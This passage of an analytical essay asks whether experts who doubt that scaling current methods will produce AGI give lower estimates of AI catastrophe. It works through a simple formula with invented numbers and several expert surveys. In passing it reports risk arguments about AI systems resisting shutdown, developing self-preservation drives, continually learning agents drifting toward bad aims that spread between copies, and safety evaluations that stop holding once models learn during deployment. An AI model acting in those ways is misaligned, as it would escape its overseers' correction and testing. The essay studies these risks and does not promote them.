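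The extra time helps only if people use it to prepare. Someone who thinks AGI is remote has less reason to fund preparations now, as in the Brookings argument that existential risk is not an urgent research priority. Competition between countries and companies could also undo any restraint the accidents produced.

How much a delay improves safety also depends on its cause. If a shortage of chips delays AGI by twenty years, researchers can spend those years studying the kind of system that will eventually become AGI. If the delay comes from a missing idea, they may spend much of that time studying a kind of system that is later replaced. A year of delay may therefore improve safety less on a paradigm skeptic's view than on the view of someone who trusts scaling but expects it to go slowly. Work that doesn't depend on the method, such as building competent regulators, would keep its value in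 both cases.

Finally, a doubter may expect AGI to be a safer kind of system. It might consist of tools that answer a question or complete a task and then stop, or it might have a design that is easier to control, such as one that reasons from explicit rules that people can read and correct. Most of those who answered AAAI's reasoning questions expected human-level reasoning to be at least half symbolic, so the hope for explicit rules is not unusual. But the rules might not stay readable once a system had millions of them.

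Tools may not remain tools either. Developers already turn LLMs into agents by running them repeatedly on a task and connecting them to other software, and customers have an obvious reason to pay more for finished work than for advice. Some doubters want to build agents from the start. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), thinks LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. If that approach succeeds, the method that replaces LLMs will be more agentic.

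Doubt could lower an estimate by pushing AGI past the period the estimate covers or by giving people longer to prepare. Both effects depend on when AGI arrives, so among people who expect it in the same year, neither gives doubters a clear reason for lower estimates. Doubters could still have lower estimates than the others if they expect AGI to be a tool or to have a controllable design, because what AGI will be like need not depend on when it arrives.

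### The routes in a formula

A simple formula shows how much each route can contribute. Let *s* be the probability that current methods suffice for AGI. If they do, let *a*1 be the chance that AGI arrives by the end date, and *c*1 the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. If current methods do not suffice, *a*2 and *c*2 are the corresponding chances for AGI built some other way. The probability of a catastrophe from AGI is then

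P = *s* × *a*1 × *c*1 + (1 − *s*) × *a*2 × *c*2

A paradigm skeptic has a low *s*. The table compares a person who gives current methods an 80% chance of sufficing with a skeptic who gives them 20%. All its numbers are invented.

| Assumptions | *a*1 | *a*2 | *c*1 | *c*2 | P if *s* = 0.8 | P if *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, both kinds of AGI equally dangerous | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.8% | 6.7% |
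| By 2035, both kinds equally dangerous | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| By 2100, the new method safer | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| By 2100, the new method more dangerous | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10.0% | 11.5% |

For the skeptic in the top row, the risk from current methods is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 1.9%, and the risk from a new method is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 4.8%, for a total of 6.7%. The two people disagree sharply about scaling, but their catastrophe estimates differ by only about two percentage points. The skeptic still gives AGI a 67% chance of arriving this century, compared with the other person's 88%. LEAP's median expert gives it 80%.

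Over the shorter period, the same doubt cuts the estimate by more than two-thirds. The skeptic's chance of AGI by 2035 is 18%, compared with 57% for the other person, because researchers would have to find and develop a new method within a few years. Both *c*1 and *c*2 are 10% in this case, so the skeptic doesn't think AGI is any safer, and the whole difference comes from when the two people expect it.

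Returning to 2100 but lowering *c*2 to 2% again makes a large difference, from 7.8% to 2.9%. Over a long horizon, doubt about scaling matters mainly if it changes how dangerous the person thinks AGI would be. A skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 0.1% can't reach that figure from the top row's assumptions just by doubting scaling more, because those assumptions give 6% even at *s* = 0. They must think that AGI is very unlikely to arrive at all, or that the chance of catastrophe if it does arrive is far below 10%.

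Removing the end date weakens the effect further. Suppose that AGI is 98% likely to arrive eventually if current methods suffice and 90% likely if they do not, and that both values of *c* are still 10%. The estimates are then 9.6% and 9.2%. The most widely cited question in the AI Impacts survey has no end date, so expecting AGI to arrive late can hardly explain a low answer alone, unless the respondent assumed an end date or thinks the extra time would make AGI much safer.

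A mild skeptic's estimate will also change little. Genewein and colleagues count better memory and continual learning as evolutions of the present approach, and completely new architectures as paradigm shifts. Someone who thinks LLMs need only an evolution of this kind will probably expect it fairly soon and expect the result to resemble today's systems. With *a*2 at 0.9 and the top row's other values, changing *s* from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the estimate only from 9.4% to 9.1%. Two people can therefore both call scaling insufficient while one has much more reason than the other for a low catastrophe estimate.

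The 2% in the third row could have either of two explanations. The skeptic may think that a different design would be easier to control, or that AGI by another method would come later and find the world better prepared. Fixing the date separates these. Suppose two people are both certain that AGI will arrive in 2050, and let *q* be the probability each gives to its being a scaled-up version of current methods. Their estimate is

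*q* × *c*1 + (1 − *q*) × *c*2

where both values of *c* now refer to AGI that arrives in 2050. If both are 10%, the answer is 10% whatever *q* is, and the doubt makes no difference. If *c*2 is still 2% with the date fixed, a person with *q* at 0.8 arrives at 8.4% and a skeptic with *q* at 0.2 arrives at 3.6%. Conditional estimates, where surveys have collected them, are therefore especially useful for testing whether doubters think AGI itself would be less dangerous.

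The formula also leaves out catastrophes from AI that falls short of AGI, the threat that Sublime emphasizes. A fuller version would add the chance that AGI doesn't arrive multiplied by the chance that lesser AI then causes a catastrophe. If that second chance is 1%, the two estimates for 2035 become 6.1% and 2.6%. The skeptic's estimate rises by more because the skeptic thinks AGI is less likely to arrive by then.

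### When the new method is more dangerous

Doubt about scaling can also raise a catastrophe estimate, as in the bottom row of the table. With the top row's figures for arrival by 2100, this happens if *c*2 is above about 16%, because 0.6 × *c*2 is then greater than 0.95 × 0.1. Doubt cannot raise the estimate for 2035 with the invented numbers. If a new method is needed, it has a 5% chance of producing AGI by then, so the risk is at most 5%, compared with 7% if current methods suffice.

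One reason for a high *c*2 is that a new method might arrive suddenly. As long as developers improve AI by scaling, they can partly predict what each generation will do from the one before. A new idea could break that pattern, and computing power would already be plentiful when it appeared. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 58 times as much computing after ten years. The inventors of a new method could then test it, scale it up and run many copies far sooner than if they had to wait for the hardware.

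Regulators might also miss an AGI built with new methods, because some existing and proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a paradigm shift might bring large gains in efficiency, and a developer could then reach AGI with a training run too small to trigger the rules.

Past progress gives some reason to expect a more gradual change. According to Genewein and colleagues, algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, largely through many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. New methods also tend to start with obvious defects that take years of engineering to remove, but that engineering may go faster if AI does much of it.

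The other worry is that current safety techniques won't carry over. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for testing models and for getting them to behave as intended assume a single base model that stays the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant. At present, its developers would train it, freeze its parameters, test it and then release it, so people would use the same model the developers tested. If the assistant learns while it serves users, the model they use is no longer quite the one that was tested.

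*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* describes several ways that continual learning could go wrong. Developers choose training tasks partly to avoid teaching bad habits, but they can't choose everything an agent encounters once deployed. An agent that remembers its own reflections might gradually revise its broader aims. If many copies share a memory, one copy's bad aims could spread to the rest. Testers would struggle to recreate months of accumulated experience before release. An agent could also learn dangerous material that its developers had removed from the original training data.

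LLMs begin by imitating human writing, and much of their familiar behavior comes from it. A related difficulty is that an agent that keeps learning needs some signal of success, such as profit or a passed test. The more it learns from that signal, the less its original imitation of people may shape what it does. A method that never used human writing would not start with that imitation.

None of this makes a more dangerous successor inevitable. The same series lists ways continual learning could help with safety. People could read memories that an agent keeps in ordinary language, developers could correct bad behavior more quickly, and an agent that remembers what it did might report on it more accurately. Much depends on whether new knowledge is stored in readable notes or in changes to the weights, which people can't easily inspect. According to the series, some kinds of effective learning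 will probably need changes to the weights.

Genewein and colleagues think the effects of true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict, so a doubter who knows only that current methods will fail has little basis for a confidently low *c*2. Suppose someone thinks a new method is equally likely to carry a 2% or a 20% chance of catastrophe. Their *c*2 is the average, 11%, slightly higher than the 10% they might give for AGI built with current methods.

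## Whether doubters rate the danger lower in surveys

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 people invited, on whether existing methods can produce AGI and whether people exaggerate the danger from advanced AI. The groups that doubted existing methods most were also the least worried, but this pattern depends heavily on a handful of AI safety researchers.

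Participants needed a master's-level understanding of machine learning (ML, the wider field that includes deep learning) or at least a year of relevant work. The academics were the most experienced group, with a median of only about five years in the field. Each person rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and said how well they knew various technical terms. Only 87 people went on to read a short text about AI and rate statements again.

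Disagreeing that "existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" comes close to paradigm skepticism. This statement is broader than the AAAI poll's statement about scaling, because someone might expect existing methods to produce AGI only after researchers combine them in a new way. Even so, only 27% agreed with the broader statement.

Field did not ask anyone for a probability of catastrophe. The survey's main statement about danger was that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated", and agreement with it is a poor guide to how likely a respondent thinks catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% could agree because they keep hearing people say 50%, while another who puts it at 1% could disagree because their colleagues never mention the subject.

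### Safety researchers and everyone else

The table gives each group's average rating.

| Group | Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | Catastrophic risks are overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Academics | 2.40 | 3.27 |
| Industry | 2.29 | 3.57 |

Across these three pairs of averages, the correlation between trusting existing methods and calling the risks overstated is −0.998, which is almost perfect. But with only three groups, the two rankings would be exactly opposite one time in six even if the beliefs were unrelated.

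Safety researchers account for nearly all of the pattern. Academics and people in industry differ by only 0.11 points on existing methods and 0.30 on risk, while safety researchers differ from both groups by more than a point on each statement.

Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and Field recruited them largely from one fellowship. Their averages of 3.57 and 1.57 may come from only seven people, because no other group size below 14 could produce either figure with whole-number ratings. Some of the ten probably skipped these statements or dropped out. If one of seven people had rated existing methods two points lower, the group's average would have fallen by 0.29, more than twice the gap between academics and industry.

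People on the same fellowship also tend to read the same papers and argue with each other, so seven of them are weaker evidence about safety researchers in general than seven people from seven institutions.

### What the individual answers add

Since group averages can't show how beliefs are related within individuals, the correlations between people's own ratings are more useful. Field drew a network of the strongest ones, keeping those of at least 0.25 in size with a p-value below .05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least that strong in a sample of that size if the two beliefs were unrelated.)

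In the network, people who thought the risks are overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They tended to doubt that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field describes two worldviews, one of AI as a controllable tool and one of AI as an uncontrollable agent.

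Some of these connections are nearly true by definition, since anyone confident that an off switch will always work is more or less saying that the risks are overstated. Still, the results suggest that experts disagree about danger largely because they expect different things of advanced AI. A person can expect AI to remain a tool whether or not they think current methods will lead to AGI.

People who doubted existing methods were more likely to agree that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field reports a correlation of −0.31 between trust in those methods and agreement with that statement (p = .0043). This correlation may be why the network diagram labels a point for the statement about existing methods, although Field's key leaves that statement out. Field also describes dismissing AGI as too distant as highly correlated with other beliefs.

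A correlation of −0.31 means that differences in one rating account for about 10% of the variation in the other. The correlation and its p-value together imply that the calculation included about 83 of the 111 people. With 83 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to −0.10, so the link is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but it could be anywhere from slight to fairly strong.

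The link is harder to interpret because the statement combines a forecast with a judgment about worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 but thinks people should prepare now would disagree with the statement. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and isn't worried would also disagree, since they don't think AGI is far away. The correlation could arise because doubters expect AGI later, because they worry less about it, or for both reasons.

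Field's paper does not report the correlation between trust in existing methods and the view that risks are overstated, which would answer the question most directly. It refers readers to an online repository for the full set of more than 15 correlation plots.

The group averages give a rough estimate of how much of any such correlation would come from safety researchers alone. Suppose ratings of both statements have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, academics and industry workers are equally numerous, and the two beliefs are unrelated within each group. The differences between groups would still produce an overall correlation of about −0.13, so a correlation of that size wouldn't show whether doubters within a profession worry less than their colleagues. It also wouldn't be statistically significant in a sample of 83, where the threshold is about 0.22.

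In the same survey, most respondents who did not say existing methods could produce AGI still thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Overall, 78% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned. Even if this included all of the 27% who said existing methods could produce AGI, the other 51% of the sample must have come from the remaining 73%, so at least about 70% of that group agreed.

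Someone can want researchers to be concerned and still put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less, and the people who did not express trust include some who gave a neutral answer. But the finding fits the averages in the table, where academics lean only slightly toward calling the risks overstated. Many of these experts seem to think the public debate exaggerates a problem that their colleagues should still take seriously.

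Some respondents explained the connection themselves. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one replied, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another did not think neural techniques could ever produce AGI, and saw the danger in using them for unsuitable tasks, such as directly controlling a vehicle. A third said current LLMs lack deep reasoning and motives of their own.

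But another respondent thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about LLMs. This is an objection to the other three answers, since a different method could still produce AGI. Field selected these answers for publication, so they show that some experts reason this way but not how many do.

The comments on the reading material suggest something similar. One participant compared an argument based on orders-of-magnitude improvements to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of extending Moore's law until computers match the brain. Another thought that trends in a graph can't predict the future at all. Both were rejecting a forecast that AGI will come, and neither comment was about how dangerous it would be. Doubters may reject an argument for AI risk that starts from scaling before they reach the part about danger. Of the texts in the survey, participants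 liked an excerpt from Stuart Russell about alignment best.

None of this evidence can separate doubt about current methods from expectations about when AGI will arrive. Field asked when people *should* build AGI, with answers ranging from as fast as possible to never. These preferences correlated strongly with how seriously people took the risk, but they don't show when people expect AGI to be built. Someone who wants AGI never to be built may expect it within five years, and may be worried for that reason.

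### Interviews from before ChatGPT

Field chose the statements after reading earlier interviews by Vael Gates, which also contain evidence on how beliefs about AGI relate to worry. Gates spoke with 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. All but five had submitted papers to one of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. The researchers' median age was about 30, and 68% worked only in academia.

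Gates asked researchers whether and when people would develop very general AI systems, perhaps with the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives. Gates mentioned that existing methods might scale up to such systems, or might hit a limit and require a paradigm shift, and invited researchers to answer regardless of which happened. The interviews therefore measure whether researchers expected AGI at all, and provide little direct evidence about paradigm skepticism.

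At some point in the conversation, 75% of the researchers said that AGI would come. Of these, 32% thought it would take less than 50 years, 40% between 50 and 200 years, and 18% longer still, while 28% gave a very wide range; some gave more than one answer. The 22% who thought AGI would never come most often said they couldn't see it happening based on current progress, so doubt about current methods did lead some researchers to rule out AGI altogether.

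Gates then argued that highly intelligent systems would be dangerous, first because they would fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and second because they would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited. Each argument persuaded 55 of the 97 researchers at some point in the interview.

Researchers who expected AGI were more likely to accept the arguments, with a correlation of 0.28 for the argument about designers' intentions and 0.27 for the one about shutdown. Gates (2022) concludes in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that expecting AGI is "approximately a prerequisite" for concern about AI risk. Those who accepted the arguments nearly always expected AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected at least one of the arguments.

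It is a little surprising that the two beliefs were related, because both arguments are about how highly intelligent systems would behave, and a person who thinks nobody will ever build one could still accept them. Perhaps people who doubt that AGI is possible also picture it as weaker or easier to control. Or they may find it hard to take seriously an argument about something they regard as science fiction.

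Among people who did expect AGI, those who expected it sooner were not consistently more receptive to the arguments. Researchers who put it less than 50 years away or more than 200 years away accepted the argument about designers' intentions more often than those in between. The people in between tended to agree most with the argument about shutdown. When the analysis assigned each person to one time range, each range had only 9 to 24 people, so these differences could easily be noise. Still, they don't support the idea that worry declines steadily the later people expect AGI.

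Researchers' interest in working on alignment followed their timelines more closely. Those who thought AGI was further away were less interested, and all three who already worked on alignment expected AGI within 50 years. But Gates was less likely to ask about this if a researcher thought AGI would never come or had rejected the arguments, so the people who answered were not a representative sample. Someone who thinks AGI would be very dangerous could also reasonably work on something else first if they expect it to be far off.

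The reasons researchers gave for rejecting the arguments had little to do with which method would produce AGI. Some thought ordinary development would produce AI that does what people intend, or that testing would catch faults before release. Others expected designers to choose objectives that give a system no reason to resist shutdown, or people or other AIs to supervise it. Someone who expects scaling to produce AGI could give any of these answers. However, seven researchers said they would need to know the type of AGI before judging its safety, which is close to the position of a doubter who has no idea what the next method will be like.

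These results need some caution because one person labeled most of the answers and could see the rest of each interview while doing so. A researcher who called an argument valid at any point counted as accepting it, even if they raised objections later. The analysis also tested many relationships, some of which would look significant by chance. Opinions also changed during the interviews, and nine of the 30 people who at some point said AGI would never happen also gave a date for it.

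### Profession, familiarity and willingness to reply

Doubters may worry less in Field's survey for reasons unrelated to their doubt, most obviously their profession. People often go into AI safety because they already expect dangerous AGI, and the work seems more urgent if they expect it from current methods. Someone who has the same fears but thinks AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet might study something else for now. Comparing safety researchers with other experts therefore means comparing people who chose their jobs partly because of the two beliefs in question.

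These people may worry because they trust current methods, or they may have adopted both views from colleagues after joining the field. A better test would compare people within the same profession. The closest comparison in Field's averages is between academics and industry workers, and the industry workers were slightly more doubtful and slightly less worried.

The 0.30-point gap between academics and industry researchers shows very little, because group differences can shrink or reverse from one survey to the next. Gates found no big difference between the two groups in how readily they accepted the risk arguments. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which Gates also examined, people in industry were *more* worried than academics. Differences by region are also unstable. According to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, researchers in the 2022 survey who had studied in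 North America as undergraduates gave significantly higher probabilities of HLMI turning out badly than those who had studied in Europe or Asia. A year later, the North American and Asian medians on that question were equal.

Where researchers work may also influence both whether they expect AGI and whether they accept the argument about designers' intentions. In Gates's data, researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to do each (correlations of 0.27 and 0.28, respectively), perhaps because they hear both ideas from the same colleagues. As a rough check, controlling for university ranking with a partial correlation lowers the correlation between the two views from 0.28 to about 0.22. Ranking therefore seems to explain only a small part of the link, although the three original correlations come from slightly different subsets of the researchers.

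Field favors a different explanation, that many skeptics don't know AI safety research. In the survey, 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the argument that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. And 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. According to the paper's summary, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

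Participants who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks were overstated (correlation of −0.23).

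That correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinions about risk, and part of it must come from the safety researchers, who know these terms because they use them at work. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Gates found only a weak tendency for researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment to be more sympathetic to the risk arguments.

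Field's reading experiment tests more directly whether learning about AI safety changes minds. Participants rated statements before and after reading one of four texts, one of which was a control. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only about 22 of the 87 participants read each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading is also very different from following a subject for years. Still, if skeptics were unworried mainly because they had never encountered the arguments, one might expect reading them to have raised concern more.

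Familiarity with safety research explains the link between doubt and low concern only if doubters know less about that research than other people do. Field's published results don show whether they do, but they show that the more worried participants knew slightly less about empirical machine learning, especially about difficult topics such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. An unworried researcher could therefore claim that technical knowledge makes people skeptical of both current methods and catastrophe. The difference is small, and safety researchers again contribute to it, so this claim is no better supported than Field's explanation.

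Who chose to reply could also have distorted the results. Field suspects that people already interested in AI safety were more likely to take the survey and skeptics less likely. If only worry affected who replied, the survey would overstate average concern but would not necessarily create a link between concern and doubt.

Doubt and worry can be correlated in a survey's replies, even if they are unrelated among the experts invited, when both affect who replies. For example, a survey might invite 1,000 experts, with 250 in each combination of doubting or trusting current methods and being worried or unworried about catastrophe. Worried experts who trust current methods might be slightly keener to reply because AI safety matters to them, and unworried doubters because they want to counter the hype. If 12% of these two groups reply and 8% of the other two, the survey receives 100 answers. Among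 those who reply, 60% of the experts who trust current methods are worried, compared with 40% of the doubters, which gives a correlation of −0.2 between doubt and worry.

Nobody knows whether something like this happened in Field's survey, but people do decide whether to answer a survey based on its subject. Thomas Dietterich declined AI Impacts' invitation after reading the questions, objecting in Scientific American that many of them came from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". This kind of distortion is less likely in Gates's interviews, because the invitations did not mention AI safety. People who expected AGI were still more receptive to the risk arguments in those interviews, although the response rate was low and no question covered scaling alone.

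Recruiting through a fellowship had a more predictable effect because it brought in people likely to be both worried about AI and confident in current methods. Safety researchers probably make up much less than 9% of AI experts. If they had made up 2% of Field's sample, the same gap between their average answers and everyone else's would have produced a correlation of about −0.04, instead of −0.13, between trust in existing methods and the view that risks are overstated.

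## What remains when timelines are held fixed

If doubters give lower catastrophe estimates only because they expect AGI later, AGI dates and catastrophe estimates must be closely related. Before attending a conference, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a February 2026 survey. Each gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI and the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities, but the correlation was only −0.25.

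### AGI dates among safety leaders

A correlation of −0.25 means that differences in when these people expected AGI account for only about 6% of the variation in their estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to +0.01, so the true link could be anywhere from moderately strong to nonexistent.

The link might look weak because the respondents' timelines were so similar. Their AGI dates ranged only from 2027 to 2045, with a median of 2033. A range this narrow can shrink a correlation even if timing matters a great deal to each person, because a correlation measures the effect of timing relative to everything else that makes people's answers differ.

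The middle half of the dates ran from 2031 to 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years. The estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. With the correlation of −0.25, these figures imply that estimates were about 1.5 points lower for each extra year before AGI. A four-year difference in dates therefore corresponds to a difference of about 6 points, which is small compared with the effect of the other reasons these people disagreed. If the slope were the same but the dates were spread three times as widely, timing would make a typical difference of 18 points, and the correlation would be about −0.61.

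That figure is probably too high for AI researchers in general. The safety leaders' average estimate was 34%. If it dropped by 1.5 points a year, it would reach zero for someone who expects AGI in about 2057 and fall below zero for anyone who expects it later, so the slope must flatten at later dates.

The choice to work in AI safety could also hide a link between late timelines and low estimates of catastrophe. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to enter the field unless they think AGI would be extremely dangerous. The people with the latest dates at a safety conference may therefore give higher estimates than others who expect AGI that late. Nobody in this group gave an estimate below 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023 on a question with no end date.

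All of the dates were at least 55 years before the 2100 deadline, so few of these respondents could have given a low answer because they expected AGI too late to count. The −0.25 therefore mainly reflects how much they thought extra preparation time would help, along with anything else associated with expecting AGI early.

The true strength of the link between timelines and catastrophe estimates limits how much timelines can explain. Suppose doubt about current methods correlates with later timelines at 0.6. If later timelines correlate with estimates at −0.25, timelines alone would produce a correlation of −0.15 between doubt and estimates. If they correlate at −0.61, timelines alone would produce a correlation of −0.37.

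A pollster might then find a correlation of −0.30 between doubt and estimates of catastrophe in a large sample. Controlling for timelines would change it to −0.19 if the weaker figure is right, or to +0.11 if the stronger one is. In the second case, doubters would be slightly more worried than other people with the same timeline.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Another way to study timing is to ask people how likely a catastrophe would be if AI progressed at a given speed. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its LEAP panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI.

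| Assumed AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The estimate under the rapid scenario is about twelve times as high as under the slow one by 2030, and about five times as high by the later dates.

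A person's overall estimate then depends on how likely they think each scenario is. Suppose someone accepts both figures for 2100 and gives the rapid scenario a 5% chance and the slow one 95%. Their estimate is 5% of 10% plus 95% of 2%, or 2.4%. If they gave each scenario a 50% chance, it would rise to 6%.

Two people who accept the same conditional figures will therefore give estimates of catastrophe that differ by at most a factor of five, even if they disagree completely about scaling. Anyone who puts the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% must also reject the 2% figure for slow progress.

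The fivefold difference includes nearly every way that pace could affect the risk. Rapid progress by 2030 makes AGI likely to come sooner and more likely to come at all this century. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters told the institute that faster progress also raises the risk by giving policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

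The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. A forecaster can therefore give a low estimate of catastrophe and still expect serious harm.

The pace of AI progress also seems to affect AI risk without changing other risks much. The institute calculated the share of total catastrophic risk that each forecaster attributed to AI. The median share among experts was about 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. For a forecaster who held all the median views, the risk from other causes would be about 5% in both cases.

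These answers hold the pace of progress fixed, but they are a poor test of whether doubters expect a safer kind of AGI. The rapid scenario gives AI only about four years to match the best people at everything, so anyone who assumes it must more or less assume that current methods, or something close to them, were enough. Doubters must set their doubt aside to answer, so their answers show how dangerous they think a scaled-up version of today's systems would be, but little about the method they expect to produce AGI.

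The slow scenario has the opposite weakness. It describes AI only as far as 2030, so one forecaster who assumes it might expect AGI in 2035 and another in 2090. Their answers could still differ because of timing. A question that assumes AGI arrives in, say, 2060 would fix the date and leave enough time for a new method.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The calculation above used invented probabilities for rapid progress because LEAP's own figure is hard to interpret. In LEAP's first survey, in 2025, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match in 2030. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

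But a predicted share of votes is not a probability, as titotal pointed out. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The panel might also judge progress wrongly. In one of titotal's examples, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid, and 20% of the time if it is slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 36%, although the forecaster's probability of rapid progress is only 23%.

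Many members probably didn't make such calculations. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Nobody can now tell which respondents were predicting votes and which were giving their own probability of rapid progress.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers who run LEAP, defended asking experts to predict votes because the institute can check those predictions in 2030, when people may still disagree about which scenario came true. He also said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepts that checkable questions are useful, but would also ask members directly for their probability of rapid progress.

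The error affects the catastrophe estimates less, because members gave them assuming a scenario had come true and didn't have to predict anyone's vote. It matters only when those estimates are combined with a probability of rapid progress. If slow progress is again the only alternative, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives an overall estimate of 3.8% for 2100, and a 36% chance gives 4.9%.

A commenter on titotal's post objected that even the slow scenario behind the conditional estimates assumed a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. If so, the panel never considered a world in which AI stalls. The risk in that world might be well below 2%, which would make the full effect of pace larger than fivefold.

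This objection has become weaker for cognitive work. The original slow scenario describes AI that rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 already go beyond that. The objection is stronger for physical work, where a skeptic who expects robots to remain clumsy for decades might still find the slow scenario too fast.

### Skeptics who expected powerful AI

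People who agree that very capable AI is coming can still disagree widely about its danger, as a project run by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023 shows. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields.

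The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

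The concerned group's median fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's final median was still roughly 170 times the skeptics'. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the political response to the newly released GPT-4 rather than to the skeptics' arguments.

Yet both groups strongly expected powerful AI, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Assuming that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, dividing each group's estimate by its chance of powerful AI gives the risk if such AI is developed, which is 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. The gap is still about 170-fold, so doubt that powerful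 AI would arrive by 2100 can't explain the skeptics' low estimates.

Timing within the century could still have mattered, because a person who expects powerful AI in 2035 and another who expects it in 2090 can both give it a 90% chance by 2100. The groups also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%, and every skeptic gave it a lower chance than every concerned participant did.

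The two groups were furthest apart on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Many skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks to need people even after AI could do 95% of cognitive work. They also expected slow progress in robotics and thought that companies or governments might leave powerful AI mostly unused. The two groups agreed on the chance of powerful AI this century, so whether they had the same timeline depends on which event is being forecast.

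The Forecasting Research Institute lists the long wait that skeptics expect between these two events as a question for further research. Doubt about current methods may partly explain it. One of the skeptics' main arguments was that AI capable of causing extinction would require fundamental breakthroughs. A skeptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus did not think that scaling up existing models would produce sentience, by which Gus seems to have meant something like independent agency. Gus expected this to require new ideas, including ways for AI to understand causes, so Gus did not think superintelligence was inevitable by 2100.

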